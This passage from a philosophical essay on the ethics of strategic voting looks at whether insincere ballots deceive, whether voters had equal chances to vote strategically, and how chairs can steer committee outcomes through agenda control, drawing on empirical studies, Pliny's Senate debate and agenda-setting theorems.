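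If Guerrero is right, strategic votes could give B more freedom than her real supporters' votes alone would. But a large margin presumably entitles her to that freedom because it shows that people trust her, and votes cast to stop A show much less trust. Anyone who knows why C's supporters voted for B can accept that the group elected her but deny that it endorsed her programme.

### Łyżwa's two defences

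Łyżwa doesn't think the expressive theory gives anyone a reason to vote sincerely. It may explain why people vote, he says, but it doesn't follow that they ought to vote for that reason. This is a good answer to someone who infers voters' duties from their psychology. It is less effective against Wodak, who can point out that people will read a vote for B as support for B, whatever the voter meant.

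Łyżwa offers two positions on which strategic voting is not wrong in popular elections. The weak position follows Dowding and van Hees in defending strategic votes that are sincere in their sense. He adds that a voter can show her sincerity by truthfully telling someone, such as a pollster, how she will vote. The strong position, which he draws from Riker's liberal view of democracy, treats voting as an "ethics-free decision-making device" whose only purpose is to keep officials under control.

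He admits that it seems arbitrary to place moral demands on some democratic institutions and exempt others. The strong position also excuses too much. If ethics had no place in elections, C's supporters would do nothing wrong by inventing a poll to frighten B's voters. The weak position already covers those who simply vote for B, so a defender of strategic voting does not need the strong one.

### Regret and better ballots

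Some recent work starts from how strategic voters feel. *Still unsure who to vote for?* (Poama 2025) summarises an article Poama wrote with Elise Rouméas, which describes strategic voting as a compromise with oneself. They count a vote as strategic only if the voter's favourite has a poor chance, so that voting for it would help the option she likes least, and if abandoning it means sacrificing something that matters to her morally or politically.

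Poama suggests that voters test themselves by imagining a vote for the party with the better chance and asking how they would feel. A voter who would feel indifferent is probably just undecided and interested in the polls. Strategic voters often report sadness, shame or disgust, and Poama quotes a Mexican voter, Arturo Erdély, who called the strategic vote "a VERY sad vote, but necessary". Mráz (2025) describes a similar burden on left-leaning voters in Europe, who may have to compromise their ideals to keep the far right out.

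This definition is too narrow for judging results, because a supporter of C who switches to B without regret changes the totals just as much as one who regrets it. But the regret is relevant to judging honesty. Regret of this kind is about what the voter had to give up, and someone can feel it without having deceived anybody, as when she sells a house she loves because she can't afford to keep it.

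Poama wants strategic voters to campaign for ranked ballots, which would let them record at least some support for their favourite. The Irish presidential election of 1990, one of Wodak's examples, shows how this can work. Brian Lenihan led on first preferences with 43.8 per cent, ahead of Mary Robinson with 38.9 and Austin Currie with 16.9. Officials eliminated Currie and transferred his votes, about three quarters of them to Robinson, who won with 51.9 per cent. Currie's supporters could rank him first and still help defeat Lenihan.

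However, ranked ballots also give voters more opportunities to say something false. The Borda count, which Poama mentions as a suitable rule, invites burying. The Irish method isn't immune to insincere manipulation either. In Tideman's runoff example, a voter who liked B best had a reason to rank C above it. Someone may therefore prefer a ranked ballot because it lets voters express more, but anyone who mainly wants to avoid insincere manipulation has a reason to keep plurality rule.

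In *Normative Assessments of Strategic Voting*, Handby proposes that we judge strategic voting in light of the possible alternatives and remedies. This seems right about blame, but not about honesty. A juror who promised to name the best entry and named another has broken her promise, even if the jury could have used a better ballot. But the supporters of C made no promise, and their ballot had room for only one name. If the group could easily have let them rank the candidates and chose not to, it has little basis for complaining that they named someone other than C.

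## Judging whether voters had an equal chance to vote strategically

A strategic ballot that deceives nobody can still be unfair to other voters, for example if only some voters knew it would work. On the fair-conduct reading, this could be a reason to doubt the result, since a group may accept strategic voting only on the understanding that everyone can do it. Mark Satterthwaite, of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, raised this worry in his 1973 doctoral thesis as one of five objections to strategic voting, all of which Dowding and van Hees answer.

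### Satterthwaite's five objections

As Dowding and van Hees report them, the objections are that strategic voting:

- gives an unfair advantage to voters who understand how to do it
- wastes effort on finding out what other people prefer
- gives voters a reason to hide their own preferences
- makes representatives' voting records a poor guide to what they want
- makes results partly random, because they depend on voters' guesses about one another.

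Dowding and van Hees accept that these things can happen, but blame unequal information for most of the harm. They also argue that the chance to gain from a strategic vote gives people a reason to learn the voting rule, work out how they rank all the options and find out roughly what everyone else wants, all of which makes democracy work better.

This reply to the worry about unequal skill is half right. Strategic voting gives nobody an unfair advantage if everyone knows how to do it. But unequal information about other voters matters here only because the voting rule rewards it. Strategic voting is no use in a majority vote between two options, so a voter gains nothing by studying the other voters. Under the Borda count, an expert can do better than a novice with the same preferences. A group could therefore reduce the inequality by informing its members or by changing its rule, and Dowding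 and van Hees don't show that informing them is better. An incentive to learn is also of little use to people who have no time to learn.

Satterthwaite thought that effort spent on strategy would distract committees from the substance of their decisions. Dowding and van Hees reply that finding out what other people want, and why, is part of the substance. People who discover that their first choice can't win may start to compromise and form coalitions. This is plausible for a committee, but in a large electorate a voter can learn all she needs from a poll. She can see with little effort that B is ahead of C, without learning why anyone supports either or deliberating with anyone.

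The example of hidden preferences comes from the 2000 American election. Bush supporters could have claimed to support Gore, so that Nader's supporters would think Gore was safe and vote for Nader. Dowding and van Hees know of no evidence that anyone did this, although Bush supporters did help Nader get on the ballot in some states. They point out that a similar trick could work with only two candidates, because some of Gore's supporters might stay at home if Bush supporters made a Gore win look certain. A voting rule that prevented strategic voting would therefore not end deceit, but it might still reduce it. Dowding and van Hees also see a virtue in deceit because it encourages people to find out more about one another, but the same reasoning would count any harm as good if it led people to protect themselves better.

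Dowding and van Hees reply that constituents only need to know how their representative votes, not what she privately thinks. This doesn't work when the vote itself is misleading. If some Republicans backed the Powell amendment only to sink the school-aid bill, their records show support for desegregation. A constituent who re-elected one of them for that reason might be disappointed the next time the issue came up. Dowding and van Hees say that constituents can judge for themselves whether a representative voted strategically, but researchers were still arguing about the Powell votes half a century later.

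Dowding and van Hees think the objection about randomness may be the strongest. They answer that voters have even more reason to inform themselves when a result is hard to predict. But sometimes nobody can get the information. When the 45/30/25 electorate used the Borda count, B won if 24 of A's supporters buried B, and C won if 26 did. No supporter of A could have found out beforehand exactly how many of the others would do it.

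In their conclusion, Dowding and van Hees concede that manipulation may lead to severe inequality, inefficiency or randomness in some cases. They say that one can condemn particular acts of manipulation and still welcome the general possibility of it. To do that, we need a way to tell which acts are unfair.

### Profiting from other people's sincerity

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own freedom under shared rules, those who benefit owe them the same restraint in return. Rawls developed this fair-play principle in 1964, applying it to schemes of cooperation that are just and benefit everyone, but work only if nearly everyone does their part. Suppose a town agrees not to water its gardens during a drought. A resident who secretly waters his lawn takes unfair advantage of his neighbours, because the reservoir has water only thanks to their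 restraint.

The one-sided case in the 55/45 Borda election looks similar. A won because its supporters ranked B last while B's supporters sincerely ranked A second. If the two sides had agreed to vote sincerely, A's supporters broke the agreement and gained because the other side kept it. If both sides are allowed to bury their rival and both do, neither exploits the other, even though C comes uncomfortably close to winning.

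However, the fair-play principle protects people who are holding back, and a sincere voter may not be doing so. If B's supporters thought of burying A but decided against it because everyone had agreed not to, A's supporters owed them the same restraint. If burying never occurred to them, their complaint is about unequal knowledge. If they knew about burying and didn't bother, it is hard to see what they can complain about. The ballots would be identical in all three cases, so to judge whether A's supporters acted unfairly, we have to find out what the group's members understood and had agreed to.

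Rawls's condition that the scheme must benefit everyone also matters. An agreement to vote sincerely suits a committee whose majorities shift, because each member will sometimes be on the larger side and want the agreement's protection. If the same 45 people lose every vote, they get little from the agreement except some protection against C, so it is less clear that they owe it to the other 55 to vote sincerely.

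Where no convention of sincere voting exists, the fair-play principle gives a voter no duty to vote sincerely, because nobody else is refraining from strategic voting for her benefit. If she refrains from burying when the other side is likely to do it, she may let that side win. She could still propose a convention of sincere voting for future votes.

*On the Moral Duties of Voters* (2024) goes further and defends a presumption in favour of tactical voting. It argues that voters exercise power over other people, so they should care mainly about justice and the general good, and should want their votes to affect the result. It allows an exception for a small party that might become a serious contender if people vote for it now. This is a good defence of C's supporters in the plurality election, but a weaker defence of burying, because it concerns the choice between a favourite and an acceptable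 candidate with a better chance.

The article also suggests that voters check for self-serving beliefs by asking whether they could defend the same view from someone else's position. A supporter of A who plans to bury B could ask whether she would accept B's supporters doing the same to A. If she would call that cheating, she believes there is a norm against burying that her own plan would break.

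### Who votes strategically in practice

Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, tested whether some groups vote strategically more than others, using survey answers from 24,923 people who voted in the British general elections of 2005, 2010 or 2015.

Eggers and Vivyan used respondents' ratings of the parties, from 0 to 10, to measure how much each voter would like each candidate to win. They then used the actual result and the typical size of forecast errors to estimate how likely each pair of candidates in the voter's constituency was to tie for first place. These chances are tiny. In Oxford West and Abingdon in 2010, where the Conservative very narrowly beat the Liberal Democrat, the estimated chance of a tie between them was about 8 in 100,000.

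From these figures they calculated what each voter could expect to gain by deserting her favourite. Let u be her ratings of the candidates, and let p(j) be each candidate's chance of winning if she votes for j. Her expected result is then p(j)·u, the average of the ratings weighted by those chances. If candidate 1 is her favourite, her incentive to vote strategically is

τ = (the highest value of p(j)·u among the other candidates) − p(1)·u.

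A voter gains by deserting her favourite if τ is above zero. This was true of about a third of the voters, and 38.7 per cent of them cast the best strategic vote. Only 3.5 per cent of the rest, who had nothing to gain, voted that way. Eggers and Vivyan call the difference, about 35 percentage points, strategic responsiveness. It would be 100 points if every voter cast the vote that served her best. It depends only on how people voted, so a voter who followed a friend's advice counts the same as one who had studied the polls.

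| Group | Cast the best strategic vote when it would help | Strategic responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 32% | 28 points |
| 30 to 59 | 39% | 36 points |
| 60 and over | 41% | 38 points |
| Low income | 37% | 33 points |
| Middle income | 37% | 34 points |
| High income | 43% | 40 points |

Education made little difference, and the income pattern varied from one election to another. The gaps by age and income also had small effects, because only a third of voters had anything to gain from voting strategically. Eggers and Vivyan estimate that the youngest group wasted about 3.3 per cent more of its votes than the oldest by not voting strategically, and the poorest about 2.3 per cent more than the richest. The gaps in turnout were larger, at about 34 and 14 percentage points. But older and richer voters have the advantage in both turnout and strategic voting, so the inequalities add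 up.

Eggers and Vivyan think their findings make Dowding and van Hees's relaxed attitude harder to defend. Differences in information, such as whether a voter had correctly predicted the local winner, did not explain the gaps in strategic voting by age or income. The age gap shrank substantially once Eggers and Vivyan accounted for voters' views on questions such as whether people should vote for their favourite party even if it is unlikely to win. Young people may care more about who governs several elections from now, and better information would not change that.

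This counts against the claim that unequal information is the real problem. But it also makes the age gap less worrying, because a young voter who knowingly supports a small party to help it grow has had the chance to vote strategically and turned it down. The income gap is harder to dismiss, since neither attitudes nor information explained it. The study measures who voted strategically, which is only indirect evidence of who had the chance to.

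A later survey in Canada found a similar pattern by income. Eggers, Rubenson and Loewen (2022), in *Who Votes More Strategically? Evidence from Canada*, report that richer and better educated voters voted more strategically, as did women and older voters, to a smaller degree. But this whole line of research is open to some doubt. Surveys suggest that voters abandon small parties about as often under proportional representation, where they should have less reason to, as under plurality rule. Eggers, Li and Rubenson argue in *Strategic voting or confounding?* that studies of both systems share a methodological flaw, so some of what looks like strategic voting may have another cause.

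A poll before the 2024 British election found the opposite pattern by age. According to Cicero Group's *Tactical voting*, 38 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 said they would vote tactically, against 28 per cent of those over 65. But the poll measured intentions, and it included people whether or not they had anything to gain from a tactical vote.

### Voters with no useful second choice

Voters with equal skill can still have unequal opportunities to vote strategically. In the hundred-voter election, C's supporters could change the winner by switching to B, but A's supporters could do nothing to counter this, however well they understood the rule. Dowding and van Hees consider this objection in the case of Nader's supporters, who seemed to have two candidates while everyone else had one. They answer that each supporter still had only one vote, and that equality doesn't require anyone to vote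 for her favourite.

This seems right, at least for plurality rule. C's supporters could affect the result only by voting for someone else, whereas A's supporters had a favourite with a real chance of winning. The rule also treats all voters alike, so anyone with the preferences of C's supporters could have done what they did.

Small differences in preference can determine whether a voter has an opportunity to gain by voting strategically. In Colne Valley in 2010, three parties had some chance of winning, with Labour in third place. By Eggers and Vivyan's calculations, a Labour supporter who liked the Liberal Democrats almost as much as Labour would have gained by switching to them. A Labour supporter who thought the Liberal Democrats were almost as bad as the Conservatives would have done better to stay with Labour. Both voters had the same ballot and the same favourite party, and nobody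 had arranged for only one of them to have this opportunity.

Such differences can also follow party lines. According to The Political Quarterly, Marta Miori and Jane Green found widespread tactical voting among Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green supporters in 2024, but much less among Conservative supporters. Conservative supporters may have been less willing to switch, or may have had fewer acceptable parties to switch to.

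### Unequal burdens of compromise

Having a useful second choice may burden voters more than it helps them. In *Voters' moral burdens, political equality, and resistance to far-right populism*, Mráz argues that it is unfair if people on one side of politics have to vote for a lesser evil in election after election. In the first round of the 2022 French presidential election, many left-leaning voters preferred Jean-Luc Mélenchon but thought Emmanuel Macron had a better chance of stopping Marine Le Pen. Moderate right-leaning voters could support Macron without compromising their convictions nearly as much.

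Mráz accepts that compromise is a normal part of democracy. His Egalitarian Moral Burdens Principle requires the burdens of compromise to be consistent with citizens' equal status as people who govern together. Burdens that fall disproportionately on one group with reasonable convictions over the long term violate this principle. His No Double Burdens Principle adds that it is unfair for these burdens to fall mainly on people who have suffered injustice or done most to fight it. He contrasts such cases with a somewhat idealised late twentieth-century Sweden, where right-leaning voters often settled for the Social Democrats. This did not threaten anyone's equal status, because the parties were close enough and the alternative mild enough.

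Mráz nevertheless thinks that the burdened voters have a duty to support the lesser evil when democracy needs rescuing, unless weightier reasons override it. The threat must be serious and imminent, and voting for the lesser evil must be necessary and effective in averting it, without requiring an unreasonable moral sacrifice. He draws on debates about refugees, in which many hold that a country must still help people in urgent need even if other countries fail to do their share. Without such an emergency, the unfairness can justify abstaining or voting for one's favourite. He also warns that parties may exaggerate the emergency to stay in power.

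The unfairness Mráz describes is hard to separate from being in a minority. Under majority rule, people far from the political centre usually have to compromise more than people near it, and this will continue for as long as few others agree with them. Mráz says his principle is about sharing compromises and doesn't require that everyone get their way equally often. But under plurality rule, supporters of a small party may be able to compromise less only by winning more people over. Ranked ballots would help, as Mráz notes, and *On the Moral Duties of Voters* defends a right to voting methods that don't force people to give up expressing their real preferences.

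On Mráz's account, C's supporters can complain about what they gave up to elect B. That complaint doesn't give A's supporters, who made no such compromise, a reason to deny that the group chose B.

### A test of equal opportunity

A usable test should set aside inequalities that come only from what people happen to prefer. On that basis, voters had an equal chance to vote strategically if three things are true:

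- The rules allowed anyone with the strategists' preferences to cast the same ballots.
- The other voters could have learned, in time and without great cost, how the rule worked and roughly how much support each option had.
- The strategists did not break an understanding that others were keeping.

When B won the hundred-voter election, voters had an equal chance to vote strategically if everyone could see the polls and nobody had promised to vote sincerely. Voters did not have an equal chance when C won after the invented poll, because B's supporters could not easily learn how much support each option really had.

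It is less clear whether A's win by burying in the 55/45 election passes. Even without discovering the plan, B's 55 supporters could have protected themselves by all ranking A last. B would then have won whether or not A's supporters buried B, as long as A's supporters still ranked A first. To see this, B's supporters needed to know only how the Borda count works and that A was their main rival. So the result passes if the organisers had explained the count to everyone and there was no agreement to vote sincerely, but it fails if only A's supporters had a reasonable chance to learn how the count worked.

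A strict proceduralist would object that voters have an equal chance if each has one ballot and the rule treats all ballots alike. She would add that people also differ in how much they know about the candidates, yet nobody thinks an election fails to express the collective will because some voters hadn't read the manifestos. "Without great cost" is also vague, so the losers could nearly always claim that they hadn't understood the rule. In her view, unequal knowledge is a reason to explain the rule better before the next vote, but it doesn't change what the group decided in this one.

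The comparison with manifestos is fair when voters could have learned the rule and didn't try, but less convincing when the people running the vote caused their ignorance. Suppose the chair explains the Borda count only to A's supporters, and the other 55 voters fill in their ballots without knowing that a second place is worth a point. Unless a written rule required the chair to tell everyone, the strict proceduralist has to accept A's win as the collective will. On the fair-conduct reading, the 55 can reply that they never agreed to a vote in which only their opponents knew how the ballots would be counted.

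## Judging a result that depended on who set the agenda

A chair who chooses the order in which a committee votes on its options can sometimes get the result she wants, even when every member knows the rules, the order and everyone else's preferences. This is easiest when the members' preferences form a majority cycle.

### A cycle with three voters

Take three voters and three options:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
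|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. Suppose the committee votes between two of the options, and the winner then faces the remaining one. If everyone votes sincerely, the option introduced last always wins. For example, if X faces Y first, X wins and then loses to Z. The chair can therefore make any option win by saving it for the last vote. In Riker's account of the school-aid bill, "no bill" came last.

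Sophisticated voting means deciding how to vote in each of a series of ballots by working backwards from the final result. In the last ballot, a sophisticated voter votes for the option she prefers. Suppose again that X faces Y and the winner faces Z. X would lose to Z in the second vote, while Y would beat Z, so the first vote is in effect a choice between Z and Y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, so they vote for Y, and Y wins. Voter 1 votes against X, her favourite, because helping X win the first vote would elect Z, which she likes least.

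The same reasoning works for the other two orders:

| First vote | Option introduced last | Winner if voters are sincere | Winner if voters are sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | Z | Z | Y |
| Y against Z | X | X | Z |
| X against Z | Y | Y | X |

Sophisticated voters elect whichever option beats the one introduced last. The chair can still get any result she likes, but she has to choose a different order. If she wants X, she should put Y last instead of X. She also has to know whether the voters are sophisticated, because if they are and she puts X last, she gets Z.

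### The trial of Afranius Dexter's freedmen

The Roman consul Afranius Dexter died violently in June 105. The Senate did not know whether his freedmen (former slaves) had killed him and, if so, whether he had ordered it. In his letter *To Ariston*, the senator Pliny the Younger describes the Senate's debate and asks a legal expert whether he handled it correctly.

Pliny proposed releasing the freedmen after interrogating them. Some senators proposed banishing them to an island, and others proposed putting them to death. Senators voted by walking to one side of the chamber if they agreed with a proposal and to the other if they did not. The supporters of death and banishment were sitting together, ready to defeat acquittal first and settle their own disagreement afterwards. Pliny demanded that the Senate count all three groups separately.

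He argued that two groups who agree only in rejecting a third proposal do not really agree. If three judges each favoured a different sentence, he said, nobody would let two of them combine their votes against the third. He also relied on the wording of the law, which required senators who favoured "any other course" to leave the proposer's side. He reasoned that someone who wanted the freedmen dead surely favoured a course other than banishment. He rejected the suggestion that acquittal should face the other two together before they faced each other, saying that this would deny the proposals an equal chance.

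Pliny won this argument, but the senator who had proposed the death penalty then withdrew his motion and joined the supporters of banishment, and his followers went with him. Pliny thought the man feared that acquittal would win a three-way count, because it had more support than either of the other proposals. Pliny does not say outright which of the two remaining proposals passed. Whitton (2010), in *Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, argues that it was banishment, and suggests a split of 45 per cent for acquittal, 25 for banishment and 30 for death to show how this could have happened.

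On those figures, a sincere three-way count would have acquitted the freedmen. But if the supporters of death preferred banishment to acquittal, and the supporters of acquittal preferred banishment to death, then banishment was the Condorcet winner, beating acquittal by 55 to 45 and death by 70 to 30. It would also have won under the procedure Pliny objected to, since the senators would have rejected acquittal by 55 to 45 and then chosen banishment over death. Pliny's change to the procedure would therefore have changed the result if everyone had voted sincerely, but strategic voting restored banishment.

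McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, counts Pliny among the first social choice theorists. The count Pliny demanded also favoured his own motion. He admitted he was unsure whether strict law or only fairness had persuaded his opponent, so it is hard to say whether the rules allowed his demand. If banishment would have won under either procedure, the result did not depend on who chose between them, and whether the rules allowed his demand matters less for judging it.

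### The flying club and the experiments

Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to choose its fleet of aircraft. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they explain that they had their own views about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. Earlier meetings had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those that remained. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting.

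A meeting can't compare several hundred fleets in pairs. It has to eliminate many at a time, perhaps by first asking how many aircraft to have, and whoever chooses the questions can affect which fleets survive. This can happen even when there is a Condorcet winner, as in the hundred-voter election. Suppose A, B and C are all on the list, and each voter always supports the side that contains her favourite of those remaining. If the chair first asks whether the group wants B or one of the other two, the group rejects B by 70 votes to 30, and C then beats A by 55 to 45. If the chair first asks whether the group wants A or one of the other two, A loses by 55 to 45, and B then beats C.

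The club could vote only once, so its decision could not show what a different agenda would have produced. Levine and Plott later ran experiments with voting committees and concluded that, within a range of circumstances, it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda. They added that nobody yet knew how wide that range was or exactly what the influence depended on.

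The experimenters had severely restricted conversation between members, which could have made the agenda look more powerful than it usually is. Members who can talk may work out where a series of questions is leading and agree on a response. Cohen, Levine and Plott therefore designed an experiment to encourage group discussion (*Communication and Agenda Influence*, 1978), and the agenda was still the predominant factor in what the groups chose. This is good evidence that agendas can influence real people who are free to talk, though Cohen, Levine and Plott acknowledge that nobody had replicated the claims about more complicated settings outside the laboratory.

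### How far a chair can lead sincere voters

Suppose three club members are choosing a site for a clubhouse, and each wants it as close to her home as possible. Their homes are at the corners of a triangle with ten-mile sides. The first site is in the middle, 5.8 miles from each home. The chair then proposes one new site at a time, and the members vote sincerely between it and the current one.

| Current site | Miles from member 1 | Miles from member 2 | Miles from member 3 | Who voted for it |
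|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | |
| After one vote | 5.8 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 1 and 2 |
| After two votes | 15.3 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 2 and 3 |
| After three votes | 15.3 | 20.8 | 11.5 | 1 and 3 |

The chair chooses each new site by roughly reflecting the current one across the line between two members' homes. The new site is a few yards closer to those two members, who vote for it, and much further from the third. The few yards are too small a difference to show in the rounded figures. After three votes, the clubhouse is at least twice as far from each member as it was at the start.

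In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that when policies vary along enough dimensions, a chair can lead sincere voters to any result she wants with the right series of proposals (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, 2023). Two dimensions, such as north–south and east–west on a map, are enough for nearly every arrangement of the members' favourite points.

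McKelvey's theorem shows what a chair could achieve if voters treated each proposal as the last. Members of a real committee choosing a site for a clubhouse would probably notice that successive votes were moving it away from all of them. The chair would also need fairly detailed knowledge of everyone's preferences and enough time to hold all the votes.

### What sophisticated voters can prevent

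If one of the options on the list is a Condorcet winner, sophisticated voters will elect it whatever order the chair chooses. If it reaches the final vote, it beats the other remaining option. In any earlier vote, at least one of the two choices keeps it in the running, and voters can work backwards from the final vote to see that this choice leads to its victory. The other choice leads either to the same result or to an option that a majority likes less, so a majority always votes to keep the Condorcet winner in.

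The chair has more scope if there is a cycle. An example from Ali and colleagues adds a fourth option, W, which all three voters rank immediately below Z:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 2 | Y | Z | W | X |
| 3 | Z | W | X | Y |

Suppose Z is the current policy. The chair has no vote, and she ranks the options W, X, Y, Z from best to worst. If the three voters vote sincerely, she can propose Y, then X, then W. Each proposal beats the previous winner by two votes to one, so W wins even though all three voters prefer Z to W.

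If she announces this order to sophisticated voters, she gets only Y. Once they have adopted Y, they will not replace it with X, because they can see that W would then beat X, and a majority prefers Y to W. The chair does better by announcing that she will propose X and then Y. If the voters reject X, Y will beat Z in the next vote. A majority prefers X to Y, so X passes and then defeats Y.

She can't get W by announcing a list of this kind. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that sophisticated voters will never accept an option that the current policy "covers". Option A covers option B if a majority prefers A to B and every option that beats A also beats B. Here Z covers W, because Z beats W and so does Y, the only option that beats Z.

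This made the chair look much weaker than McKelvey had suggested. But Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz objected in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) that the reassuring results covered only amendment agendas, in which each new proposal faces the winner so far. Agendas in Congress and in committees are often different. They showed that, even when members vote strategically, the agenda has more influence on the result if we consider all the types common parliamentary practice allows.

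Another procedure is to vote on the options one at a time and adopt the first that gets a majority. Suppose the chair announces votes on W, then X, then Y, with Z kept if all three fail. If the committee got as far as Y, Y would pass, because a majority prefers it to Z. Knowing this, a majority would pass X when it came up. Voters 2 and 3 know that too, and they prefer W to X, so they adopt W in the first vote. All three voters end up worse off than under Z, despite sophisticated voting. More generally, with a fixed agenda of this type, the chair can get any option that a chain of majority preferences connects to the current policy, a result Ali and colleagues trace to work by Nicholas Miller in 1977.

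### A chair who decides what to propose as she goes

Real chairs often wait to see how one vote turns out before choosing the next proposal. Waiting gives a chair useful flexibility, but she can't commit to a plan in advance, so it is not obvious whether she gains. Ali and colleagues study a chair who makes every proposal in a fixed number of rounds. In each round she proposes a policy, the members vote between it and the current policy, and the winner becomes the current policy for the next round. The winner of the last round takes effect.

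In the example with W, the result depends on the current policy and the number of rounds left:

| Current policy | Result with one round left | Result with two rounds left | Result with three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Y | X | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |

With one round left, the chair proposes the option she likes best among those that would pass. With two rounds left and Z in place, she can propose Y. If the voters reject Y, they will get it anyway in the last round. If they accept it, she will propose X next and X will pass. A majority prefers X to Y, so Y is accepted. With three rounds left, she proposes Y again. Rejecting Y now leads to X, and accepting it leads to W. Voters 2 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept Y, even though it is the option voter 3 likes least.

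All three voters still prefer Z to W, and any two of them could keep Z by rejecting every proposal. But they can't rely on one another to do so, because if Z were still in place in the last round, the chair would propose Y, and voters 1 and 2 would vote for it.

Ali and colleagues prove a general theorem about this procedure. For a finite list of options among which nobody is indifferent, it says that the chair gets her favourite from any starting point if two conditions hold:

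- The number of rounds is at least the number of options minus one.
- For every option except the chair's favourite, there is another option that both she and a majority of the voters prefer to it.

They call the latter condition "manipulability". If it fails, there is at least one starting point from which she can't get her favourite, however many rounds she has. The theorem also assumes that everyone looks ahead correctly and that each member votes as though her vote might decide the outcome.

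The chair's control over the result is usually limited when the question has only one dimension, such as a tax rate. Suppose the current rate is 10 per cent, the median voter wants 20, the chair wants 40, and everyone prefers rates closer to her own favourite. The chair can get just under 30 per cent, because the median voter slightly prefers that to 10, but a majority will reject any higher rate.

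Manipulability almost always holds when policies have three or more dimensions and voters judge them by their distance from a favourite point. It always holds when the group is dividing money. Suppose three voters have £30 each and the chair has nothing. She proposes to take one voter's £30 and give each of the other two a penny, and those two vote in favour. She then takes the second voter's money, and then the third's, each time giving a penny to each of the other two. After three rounds she has nearly £90. Ali and colleagues show that voters who look ahead do no better.

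The agenda setter can be sure of getting her favourite outcome under any voting rule that gives no single voter a veto. Requiring a larger majority only delays her. If q of the n voters must approve each proposal, she needs n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, so a threshold of ninety out of a hundred voters means ten rounds. If a dispute has only one or two dimensions, she can also gain by adding a settled issue, because the extra dimension makes the whole package manipulable.

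These results apply to an idealised chair who knows what everyone wants and faces no rival proposals, but there is some evidence that real chairs also benefit from their position. Ali and colleagues cite findings by Berry and Fowler that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, and by Fouirnaies that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with procedural authority. Both findings suggest that the members' foresight does not cancel the chair's advantage, though neither shows that chairs get everything they want.

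### When no agenda can change the result

Anesi and Yu (2025), in *No Way Out*, argue that a group is exposed to a different kind of manipulation even if its preferences always produce a Condorcet winner. They imagine a committee that chooses a policy in each of several periods and learns about a policy only by trying it. An interest group wants the committee to use policy P as often as possible.

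Suppose that, left alone, the committee would choose Q in the first period and P in the next two. The interest group could force it to choose P first, but this might backfire. The members would then know more about P and nothing new about Q, so they might move on to another policy and never return to P.

This can't happen if there is always a Condorcet winner. Q was the Condorcet winner at the start, so it still beats every other untried policy, and the committee must choose either P or Q in the second period. If it chooses Q, it will have tried both policies once, as it would have without interference, and will choose P in the third period. The interest group gets P at least twice, so it loses nothing by forcing P in the first period. Anesi and Yu prove a more general version in which nobody can predict what the committee will learn.

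They conclude that no policy-making environment can be entirely immune to manipulation. This goes a little further than their theorem, which shows that pushing a policy never backfires in such a group, but not that anyone has the means to push it. The theorem does show that a Condorcet winner can still reflect outside influence. The members may sincerely prefer P in the third period partly because of what they learned from an earlier, captured decision.

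### When the chair's power replaces the group's choice

A strict proceduralist can defend W's victory over Z because the chair used only the powers of her office, a majority approved each step, and any two members could have stopped her. The actual-preferences reading gives no grounds for objecting either, since sincere voters would have accepted the same three proposals. Even under the fair-conduct reading, W is acceptable if the members had agreed that only the chair could make proposals.

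Yet it is strange to call W the will of the group when every member prefers Z to W. The committee voted between Y and Z, X and Y, and W and X, but never between W and Z. If any member had been able to propose Z at the end, it would have passed unanimously.

This suggests asking whether members who disliked where the agenda was leading could have put another option or another order to a vote. If they could, the chair's power was part of the group's procedure. If only the chair could, the members may have accepted the result, but she chose between it and the options she withheld. For example, when a chair offers the hundred voters only A and C, they choose C. C's win stands as the group's choice if anyone could have added B and nobody did, but if the chair refused to allow B, she decided that B would not win.

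A chair who only chooses the voting order during a cycle fares better under this test. Suppose she picks an order that elects Y in the example with X, Y and Z. Voters 1 and 3 would prefer the order that elects X, voters 2 and 3 would prefer the order that elects Z to that one, and voters 1 and 2 would then prefer the original order. Letting the members vote on the order would therefore produce the same cycle again. Some person or rule has to break it, and leaving the choice to a chair whom the members can overrule seems as good a way as most.

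A group that knowingly gives its chair sole control over proposals, perhaps to save time, has authorised her to decide, and a proceduralist could say that this makes her choices the group's own. But a club that lets its treasurer choose a bank has not formed a view about banks, even if the treasurer's choice binds it. The more freedom the chair has, the more her decisions are like the treasurer's. The median voter limits what she can get when the group sets a tax rate, but when it divides a budget, she may get her favourite division whatever the members want. If a procedure's result depends only on one person's wishes, it is hard to call it a suitable way of finding out what a group has decided.

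### Comparing the remedies

Open amendment, which lets any member propose an option, is the most direct remedy for a chair who leaves options out. Someone will usually propose a Condorcet winner if there is one, and no member would leave W in place if she could make the last proposal. Ali and colleagues extend their theorem to what they call open-rule bargaining, but the chair still makes every proposal there, so the result doesn't cover amendments by members. Open amendment also lets members propose killer amendments. Powell used this freedom to propose his condition on school aid. In a cycle, open amendment may also give the chair's advantage to whoever makes the last proposal.

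Rotating the right to propose spreads power over a long series of decisions, but it may do little to spread power within any one of them. Ali and colleagues cite a model of pork-barrel politics, by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, in which different members propose in turn and the last proposer is effectively a dictator. In another model, where accepting a proposal ends the discussion, the first proposer can take everything if members can predict even a little about who will have bargaining power later. This is a reason to pick proposers at random and announce each name as late as possible, though that may not be enough. Even a perfectly random draw may only give everyone the same chance of being the person who decides, which is fairer than a permanent chair but still leaves the decision to one person, as drawing a single ballot at random would.

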